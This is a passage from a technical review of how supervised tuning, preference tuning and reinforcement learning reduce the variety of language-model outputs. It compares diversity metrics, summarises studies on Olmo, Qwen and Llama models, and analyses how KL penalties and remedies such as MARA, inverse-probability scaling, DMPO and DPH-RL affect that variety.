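| Sixteen different answers, each pair with similarity 0.875 | 0.125 | 2.0 |

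The last two samples have the same embedding distance, although one is almost pure repetition. The first and last have nearly the same Vendi score, although one contains two unrelated ideas and the other contains sixteen variations on one theme. Counting distinct n-grams can give a different result from both measures, because a model that rewords one idea sixteen times uses many different word sequences.

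For tasks with checkable answers, researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If each answer is right with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so it rises with accuracy as well as with useful variety.

### Supervised tuning, best-of-n and PPO

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, made the first controlled comparison of these methods. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, using β = 0.05 for PPO, and sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts.

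PPO's summaries of a single post were much less varied than the SFT model's, both in distinct n-grams and in embedding distance. A third measure, which uses a classifier to check whether summaries imply or contradict each other, showed no meaningful difference.

Kirk and colleagues then took one summary of each post and measured the variety of that set. PPO again scored lower than SFT, but the gap was much smaller. This suggests that PPO pushed summaries of unrelated posts towards a common style. Best-of-n with 16 samples also used a reward model, but its summaries were about as varied as SFT's or more so, so selecting answers with a reward model doesn't explain the loss of variety across posts. The single-post comparison, where PPO lost the most variety, did not include best-of-n.

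Kirk and colleagues' variety results cover only summaries. Their early tests on general instructions showed no meaningful difference, which they attribute to measures designed for short texts. They compared PPO with the SFT model, not the base model, so their results don't show how much variety SFT had already removed. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* examined each stage and found that SFT and reward-based tuning differ in how they affect the variety of next-token predictions and of whole outputs.

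### Following one base model through each stage

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss from the base model onwards. They used 13 published checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions. The checkpoints belong to three lines of training:

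- The Think line learned from about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two teacher models, then went through DPO and reinforcement learning.
- The Instruct line went through the same three stages, but its SFT data came from more sources and contained no reasoning traces.
- The RL-Zero line applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with different rewards for its six variants.

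The next table gives the change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8 in the two lines with SFT, though wording often became more varied. On story prompts, the Think line's EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. All the models used the same sampling settings. The base model's recommended settings would have raised its embedding distance only slightly, so temperature can't explain the loss.

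The Instruct row needs careful reading because its SFT stage started from the Think line's SFT checkpoint, not from the base model. That checkpoint had 38% of the base model's variety. The second round of SFT, on broader data, raised this to 62%, so some of the lost variety was recoverable.

DPO removed about a tenth of the remaining variety in the Think line, compared with more than a third in the Instruct line. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO removed little from the Think line because little was left, but that doesn't fully explain why the share was smaller too. They propose that once a model's answers have become similar, the preferred and rejected answers are both close to what it already writes, so DPO's gradients are small.

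The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On GSM8K's math problems, the Instruct line regained 21 points during DPO and then lost 37 during reinforcement learning.

The 93% for RL-Zero is limited evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety. The six models solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. RL-Zero may have kept its variety partly because training changed it so little, at least on GSM8K.

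Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning first. Variety stayed low on most tasks but rose for summaries of Reddit posts, where the final model's embedding distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35, though the summaries became much worse. This rise contradicts the paper's claim that answering without reasoning did not restore variety on any task.

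The paper's broader conclusion is that the training data determines when variety disappears. The data is a plausible cause, but the lines also differ in their starting checkpoint, answer format and preference pairs, so the comparison can't isolate the data's effect. SFT also always came first, when the models had the most variety to lose. All the checkpoints come from one model family at one size, so other models may lose different shares of their variety at each stage.

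### Fewer mistakes or fewer ideas?

A base model's answers vary partly because many of them are wrong in different ways, and removing those answers is an improvement. Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate this effect from a loss of variety among the correct answers. They measured embedding distance on six tasks with checkable answers, first over all 16 answers and then over only the correct ones.

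Dividing the fall among right answers by the fall among all answers gives a rough estimate of how much of the loss is narrowing. These are the results for the final Instruct model:

| Task | All answers: base → tuned | Right answers: base → tuned | Share due to narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
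| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

Nearly all the variety lost on HumanEval was among wrong programs, while most of the loss on the other tasks was among right answers. Karouzos and colleagues attribute 38% of the loss on MBPP to narrowing among right answers, but that figure appears to be the share due to removing wrong answers.

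The estimate is rough because it includes only prompts with at least two right answers. The base model meets that condition on fewer prompts, presumably the easier ones, so the two models are measured on different sets of prompts.

Filtering by quality can reverse the comparison. According to Karouzos and colleagues, Shypula and colleagues found that preference-tuned models are more varied when only high-quality answers are counted.

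### Opinions

Both the Think and Instruct models kept only 22% of the base model's variety on PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial subjects. Embedding distance doesn't show which opinions disappeared, or whether the models could still express them if asked.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested this directly with questions about everyday decisions. Each question has two reasonable options, which reflect opposite sides of a cultural difference such as individualism and collectivism. They trained models to favour one side, then tested them on new questions, both with neutral prompts and with instructions to answer from a stated point of view.

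With SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all the neutral questions within a small fraction of the first epoch. As training continued, they became worse at following instructions to take the other side. DPO and RLHF had the same two effects. Training used only multiple-choice questions, but the models' free-form answers changed too. Some models could still argue for the other side after they stopped choosing its option.

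Models that failed to take the other side usually also failed to recognise which option matched it, so the loss went beyond a refusal to follow instructions. Dierking and colleagues then trained Llama models briefly on recognition questions alone, which raised both recognition and the ability to take either side from near zero to over 90%. The models largely kept their trained default. The recognition prompts resembled the test prompts, which may explain some of the recovery.

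These experiments show that post-training can make a model worse at expressing a view. They don't show that deployed models have lost this ability to the same extent, because the experiments used preferences that mostly pointed in one direction, while commercial models are trained on many objectives at once.

### Open-ended writing

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sampled 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots. For 79% of the model-request pairs, the average similarity between answers was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page word for word.

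*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) shows that these similarity scores overstate how alike the answers are, because answers to the same prompt share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. Even pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the effect is real but smaller than it first appears.

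Counting ideas avoids this problem. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 recent models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. Among answers from 43 of the models that Jiang and colleagues had used, the figure was 90.2%. People also readily compare time to a river, so without human answers for comparison, nobody can tell how much of this repetition is a fault of the models. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from crowd workers but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of the responses.

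The less common metaphors had not disappeared. When prompts asked for something startling or unlike other models' answers, the most common idea made up about 35% of the answers that could be classified, down from 48%, averaged over 12 topics. But the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly. All these figures describe finished models, so they don't show how much of the repetition comes from preference tuning.

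### Why more right answers can mean fewer solved problems

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 1% of the time. With 256 attempts, it almost certainly solves the first and has a 92% chance of solving the second. If training raises the first probability to 90% and lowers the second to zero, average pass@1 rises from 25.5% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

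Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, measured a milder loss of variety. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model for 20 passes over the MATH training problems. Between the 5th and 20th passes, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues dispute other researchers' view that such falls are evidence that reinforcement learning adds no new ability. They found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable, which hid the gain. When they trained only on problems with no right answer among eight samples, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks.

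They argue that if a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is already near 100%, so further training on it can't help by that measure. This is slightly too strong. A model with a true success rate of 1% on a problem has an 8% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts, but its pass@256 is only 92%.

A model can also lose variety without any fall in pass@k. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, therefore measure the chance that two right answers use different solutions:

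1 − Σ_c q_c²

where q_c is the share of right answers that use solution c. Suppose a puzzle has two solutions, and a model is right 20% of the time, using each equally often. After training it is right 90% of the time but uses the first solution in 80% of its right answers. Pass@8 rises from 83% to nearly 100%, and the expected number of different solutions in eight attempts rises from 1.1 to 1.8. But the chance that two right answers differ falls from 50% to 32%.

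One benchmark contains puzzles, algebra and programming tasks, with a program that identifies which solution each answer uses. By this measure, the variety of solutions from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model fell in 14 of 15 comparisons before and after reinforcement learning. The model solved 73 of 128 programming problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 after Dr. GRPO.

A model can become more accurate without losing variety. d'Aliberti and colleagues stored one example of each solution the model found and kept training on all of them equally. This raised both accuracy and the variety of right answers at three model sizes.

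### When is lost variety a cost?

Tuning is meant to reduce variety when that removes errors or unsafe answers, and the loss does little harm when a user wants one correct answer. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but raised the Think model's by only 0.4 points. The Think model's first answer was right 93% of the time, still more often than the base model's most common answer.

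Losing variety does more harm when someone plans to sample many answers and can check them. On HumanEval, the Think model beat the Instruct model with one attempt, by 87.7% to 81.2%, but with 16 attempts the Instruct model led by 98.2% to 95.7%. Low variety can also hold back further training, as it seems to have done in the DAPO team's first GRPO run.

An AI judge preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, but variety, measured by the Vendi score for 16 stories, fell from 6.9 to 2.6. Someone who wants one good story is better off with the tuned models, while a writer looking for a range of ideas may not be. On contested questions, a narrow range of default answers is a more serious problem, especially if the model also becomes worse at expressing the other side when a user asks for it.

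## Does the KL penalty protect variety?

The KL penalty discourages a model from dropping any answer that the reference model gives, but this effect can be very weak. How much variety survives depends on β, the gaps between rewards and how varied the reference model's answers were. Even a strong penalty can't restore variety that supervised fine-tuning removed, because the reference model is usually the fine-tuned one.

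### What the target keeps

Dividing the tilted policy's probabilities for two answers to the same prompt cancels Z, as in the derivation of DPO, and leaves their odds:

π_tilt(y_1) / π_tilt(y_2) = (π_ref(y_1) / π_ref(y_2)) × exp((r(y_1) − r(y_2))/β)

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this formula to argue that the objective destroys variety however well a developer optimises it.

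Small gaps in reward become large gaps in probability when β is low. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.1, the higher-scoring answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. At β = 0.001, a common setting, it becomes 2.7 × 10^43 times as likely. A learned reward model can easily score two equally good answers 0.1 apart, and at this lower β the tuned model would then almost never give the lower-scoring one.

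If two answers have equal rewards, the odds between them stay the same as in the reference model at any β. In the example with answers A, B and C, where A and B have a reward of 1 and C has a reward of 2, A stays 2.8 times as likely as B. Changing β only moves probability between C and the other two. The same is true of verifiable rewards, since every right answer gets a reward of 1. If the reference model solves a problem by one method 1,000 times as often as by another, so does the tilted policy.

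"Collapse" fairly describes what happens at low β when rewards are unequal, but it fits less well when all right answers earn the same reward. In that case, the tilted policy has exactly as much variety among right answers as the reference model. If reinforcement learning with equal rewards makes the right answers more alike, either training has not reached the tilted policy or there was no KL penalty.

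*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same optimum that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because the tilted policy gives every answer some probability if the reference model does. This is true only in the sense that no answer's probability reaches zero. At β = 0.1, answer A's probability falls from 0.70 to 0.0006.

### Why "mode-seeking" is not the whole story

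Many researchers blame the loss of variety on the direction of the KL divergence. Textbooks describe the reverse KL as mode-seeking and the forward KL as mass-covering, and usually illustrate this by fitting a single bell curve to a target with two peaks. Minimising the reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, because the reverse KL heavily penalises probability in the gap between the peaks, while minimising the forward KL stretches the curve over both.

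GX-Chen and colleagues point out that the contrast between the two divergences arises because a single bell curve cannot have two peaks. A flexible enough model can match the target exactly, making both divergences zero, so the result depends on the target's shape. Training with the usual penalty reduces KL(π‖π_tilt), so if π_tilt has two peaks, a policy that matches it also has two.

The odds formula was tested in a simulation with two rewarded regions. One had a reward of 0.75. The other had a reward of 1, but its log-probability under the reference model was 1.9 nats lower. The formula predicts that the region favored by the policy switches at β = 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13. The trained policy put more probability on the region with reward 0.75 at β = 0.15, and on the region with reward 1 at β = 0.10.

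A forward-KL penalty gives a different target, but A and B still keep their 2.8 to 1 ratio. In fact no penalty of the form Σ π_ref f(π/π_ref), with f strictly convex, can change that ratio. At the optimum, every answer with positive probability satisfies

r(y) = β f′(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + constant

Two answers with equal rewards must have equal values of f′, and so equal ratios π/π_ref. Another divergence of this kind changes how far the policy moves towards better answers, but it can't even out the probabilities of equally good ones.

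### Minority preferences

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) identifies a related bias from the KL penalty and calls its extreme form preference collapse. Suppose a question of taste has two answers, and 80% of labellers prefer the first. A developer might want the model to give the second answer 20% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the answers' rewards differ by log 4, so the tilted policy multiplies the reference odds of the first answer over the second by 4^(1/β). The table shows how often the tilted policy gives the second answer.

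| Reference model's share for the minority's answer | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69% | 36% | 0.0009% |
| 50% | 20% | 6% | 0.0001% |
| 10% | 3% | 0.7% | 0.00001% |

Only one cell has the true share. A low β exaggerates the majority's lead, and at β = 1 the target still keeps any imbalance in the reference model. If that model already gives the majority's answer a higher probability, the two effects add up.

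The paper's remedy is a regulariser that makes the policy match the labellers' preferences. In the simplest case, an entropy bonus with weight 1 and no reference model does this, because the optimal policy is then proportional to exp(r), which gives 80% and 20%. But the reference model also keeps text fluent, and matching preferences is the wrong goal when the minority has made a mistake.

### What the penalty protects against

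The odds formula describes the end of training, but the model can also lose variety during training, and the argument for the penalty is stronger there. Without the penalty, any mixture of right answers earns the same reward, so the objective does not determine which mixture the model learns.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show how the mixture drifts. Write p_i for the probability of outcome i and a_i for its advantage. In a simple model with one adjustable score per outcome, gradient ascent on the average reward gives

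d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

Suppose two right outcomes have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and the model is wrong the rest of the time. The average reward is 0.8, so both right outcomes have an advantage of 0.2. The first outcome's score rises faster than the second's, at a rate of 0.12 rather than 0.04, only because the model samples it more often.

Sinha and colleagues overstate the case when they conclude that collapse is inevitable and that a KL penalty can only soften it. Adding a penalty changes the objective, and the new optimum has specific odds of A to B. Suppose drift has made A 99 times as likely as B, while the reference model makes it 2.8 times as likely. B's penalised reward then exceeds A's by β log(99/2.8), or about 3.6β, which pushes B's probability back up. At β = 0.1 the difference is 0.36, a strong correction when a right answer earns 1. At β = 0.001 it is 0.004,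 and noise may well swamp it.

A model can keep losing variety by chance even after it stops making mistakes. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, studied models that learn to find paths through a network of points, with a reward of 1 for any valid path. They prove that without a KL penalty, once every path the model produces is valid, variety on average either stays level or falls. If two valid paths are equally likely, training reinforces whichever one the model happens to sample, which might leave them at 60% and 40%. Training does not correct this imbalance, and over many updates one path can take over. However, their proof uses policy gradients without a baseline. In GRPO or RLOO, when every answer in a group is right, all the advantages are zero, so this drift would stop.

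With a penalty of weight λ, the stable policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each next step by exp(q/λ), where q is the chance that the step leads to a valid path. This helps keep a valid but unusual step from vanishing, but it also helps keep that step rare.

They tested this with a one-layer transformer on a random network of 100 points, measuring variety by counting the different valid paths among 100 samples for each pair of endpoints. Without a penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs but eventually produced only one path per pair, and its accuracy on new pairs fell as variety declined. With a penalty, it kept many paths, but a larger λ lowered training accuracy and limited the gains on new pairs. Wang, Shen and colleagues suggest that this explains the conflicting reports about the penalty, since it helps when the starting model is capable but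 limits improvement when the model is weak. Their model is tiny, so the experiment is better evidence that the trade-off exists than of its size in a large language model.

### MARA: higher rewards for unlikely answers

If the target is the problem, a developer can choose a better target. GX-Chen and colleagues do this with mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a threshold above which an answer counts as good. In each batch, the good answer with the highest reference probability becomes the anchor, z, and every good answer y gets a new reward:

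r(z) + β log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y))

The correction exactly offsets the reference model's preference for the anchor. With β = 0.1 and a threshold of 1, all three answers in the example count as good and A is the anchor. The rewards become 1 for A, 1.10 for B and 1.26 for C, and the tilted policy produces each answer a third of the time. B now has an equal share, but C appears no more often than the others even though it is better. With a threshold of 2, only C would count as good and MARA would change nothing.

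One test asked Qwen2.5-3B to produce either 1 or 2 in a set format, with equal rewards for both. With an ordinary KL penalty, at several values of β, all but one run ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model already preferred. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often. The target is only part of the problem, because the exact tilted policy would have kept the starting model's odds and so could never have favoured 2, as some of the ordinary runs did.

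A harder test used a learned reward model to train Qwen3-1.7B on requests from real chatbot users.

| Method | Training reward | Separate reward model | Embedding variety | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

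MARA did better on the separate reward model, which suggests less over-optimisation. The evidence on variety is mixed. Only the forward-KL version clearly gave more distinct answers than RLOO, since the counts have standard errors of about 0.25, and neither version raised embedding variety. In two drug-design tasks, MARA found 4% to 12% more high-scoring molecules than the standard method, REINVENT, with about the same structural variety.

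For long texts, a perfect optimiser of MARA's exact target would also put most of its probability on strange wordings that still pass the threshold. The target gives equal probability to each good answer, not to each idea, and there are far more strange ways to word a correct solution than natural ones. For good answers, the correction cancels the reference term in the penalty and leaves only the entropy term, which produced varied gibberish when Ziegler and colleagues used it alone. Real training stops long before it reaches the exact target, but the reward still has to give bad writing a low score.

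### Rewarding rare outcomes and matching distributions

Sinha and colleagues' remedy, inverse-probability scaling, divides each answer's reward by the frequency of its outcome in the sampled group. Suppose all 16 answers in a group are right, but 12 reach one solution and 4 reach another. In ordinary GRPO, the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero. With the scaling, the rewards become 1.33 and 4, which give advantages of −0.58 and 1.73, so the rarer solution becomes more likely. If the split were eight and eight, all the advantages would be zero. In the idealised analysis, training settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its unscaled reward.

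They tested it on HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems with a known set of valid solutions, and measured the share of those solutions that the trained model found. All the methods included a KL penalty towards the pretrained model.

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| GRPO with inverse-probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

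These are the largest gains in variety from any of the remedies, and they come from counting solutions directly. But the 43.9% came from the best of 15 combinations of group size and scaling limit. The others ranged from 17.6% to 42.2%, and with groups of four the method barely beat GRPO. It also needs a way to tell when two answers have the same outcome, which is much harder for essays than for graphs.

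Their drug-design results are less convincing. On one task, the method found 1,478 molecules with rewards above 0.80, while REINVENT found only one such molecule in 5,000 evaluations. But GX-Chen and colleagues report that on a task with the same name and threshold, REINVENT found its first 100 such molecules in about 1,400 evaluations. Either the set-ups differed or the REINVENT baseline run failed.

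*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces distribution-matching policy optimisation (DMPO), which adds a term to GRPO's loss. For each group of answers, DMPO computes target shares proportional to exp(r/α), where α is a temperature. It also computes the policy's shares from each answer's average log-probability per token, and penalises the squared difference between the two sets of shares. Two right answers in a group get the same target share even if the policy is much more likely to give one of them. Li, Li and colleagues describe the term as an approximation to the forward KL, and say they use squared error because the forward KL's gradient can explode. The approximation covers only answers that the policy has just sampled, so it can't bring back a solution that the policy no longer gives.

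On hard optimisation problems such as route planning, DMPO raised solution quality, measured relative to a conventional solver, from 40.1% with GRPO to 43.9% on text problems and from 38.4% to 43.1% on visual ones. Average accuracy on mathematics rose from 42.5% to 44.5%. These figures measure quality, not the number of different solutions, and DMPO's policy had lower entropy than GRPO's. DMPO may help the model search better, but the results don't establish that its answers are more varied.

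The exact targets for the three-answer example differ as follows. The last row uses DMPO's matching term alone, with α = 1, and treats each answer as a single token.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Reverse-KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Forward-KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| MARA, threshold of 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
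| Inverse-probability scaling | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| DMPO | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 |

The last three treat A and B equally because they ignore differences in the probabilities the reference model assigns to good answers. This helps when those differences are an accident of the training data, but hurts when they reflect a quality the reward doesn't measure, such as clear writing.

### Can another divergence do better?

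*Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) extends DPO to divergences other than the reverse KL. The implicit reward becomes β f′(π/π_ref), which for the forward KL is −β π_ref/π. In its experiments, the reverse KL usually gave the best alignment with preferences but reduced variety, and other divergences gave different compromises between alignment and variety.

*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger claim for the forward KL. It attributes the fall in pass@k during reinforcement learning to the reverse KL, and proposes a method called DPH-RL. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt eight times, and the prompts it gets right nearly every time go into a "mastered" set. On the other prompts, the model trains for reward with no penalty. On mastered prompts it gets no reward, and a divergence term keeps it close to the starting model's correct answers. With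 the forward KL, this amounts to supervised fine-tuning on those answers. Another version uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both models with their average.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries using one dataset, Bird, and also tested it on another, Spider, and on mathematics. "Greedy" means the model always picks its most likely next token. The mathematics column averages pass@k over six benchmarks.

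| Method | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, greedy | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| DAPO | 60.0% | 69.0% | 71.1% | 76.7% | 52.6% |
| Reverse-KL penalty | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
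| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

On the training task, the reverse KL preserved pass@16 as well as the forward KL did, and both preserved it better than no penalty. DPH-RL's clear advantage was on Spider and mathematics, where it prevented much of the forgetting.

These results seem to contradict GX-Chen and colleagues, who found that ordinary training lost variety with either KL, but the two groups used the forward KL differently. GX-Chen and colleagues analyse a reward and a penalty on the same prompt, where low β or unequal reference odds can leave one answer dominant. DPH-RL removes the reward from mastered prompts, so the target there is the starting model's correct answers, with all their variety. The reverse-KL baseline applied both reward and penalty to every prompt, so it differs from DPH-RL in more than the direction of the KL.

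Whose answers are used probably matters more than the direction of the KL. Suppose the policy's probability of giving B has fallen to one in 10,000. A group of 16 samples will include B about 0.2% of the time, so a penalty on the policy's own samples can rarely restore it. The reference model still gives B a quarter of the time, so training on its answers keeps giving the policy examples of B. Li, Zhou and colleagues also say that their reverse-KL baseline follows the standard GRPO implementation. If that baseline put k3 in the loss, as GRPO's default code does, its expected gradient already followed the forward KL at each token, and the main difference was whose answers it used.

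Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They began with a model that wrote queries in five styles and sampled 32 answers to each question after training. With the reverse-KL penalty, most answers were in one style, while the forward-KL version kept more of the styles. If all five styles are equally likely to be correct, the tilted policy would have kept them in their original proportions, so the penalty's target was varied enough but training did not reach it.

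GX-Chen and colleagues want every good answer to be about equally likely, while Li, Zhou and colleagues want the model to keep solving the problems it could solve before. A policy that gives A 2.8 times as often as B meets only the second standard.

Rehearsing old answers also has a drawback. When Li, Zhou and colleagues applied the Jensen–Shannon term to every prompt, alongside the reward, pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6%, above the starting model's 75.0%, but greedy accuracy fell to 57.4%, below that of GRPO with no penalty.
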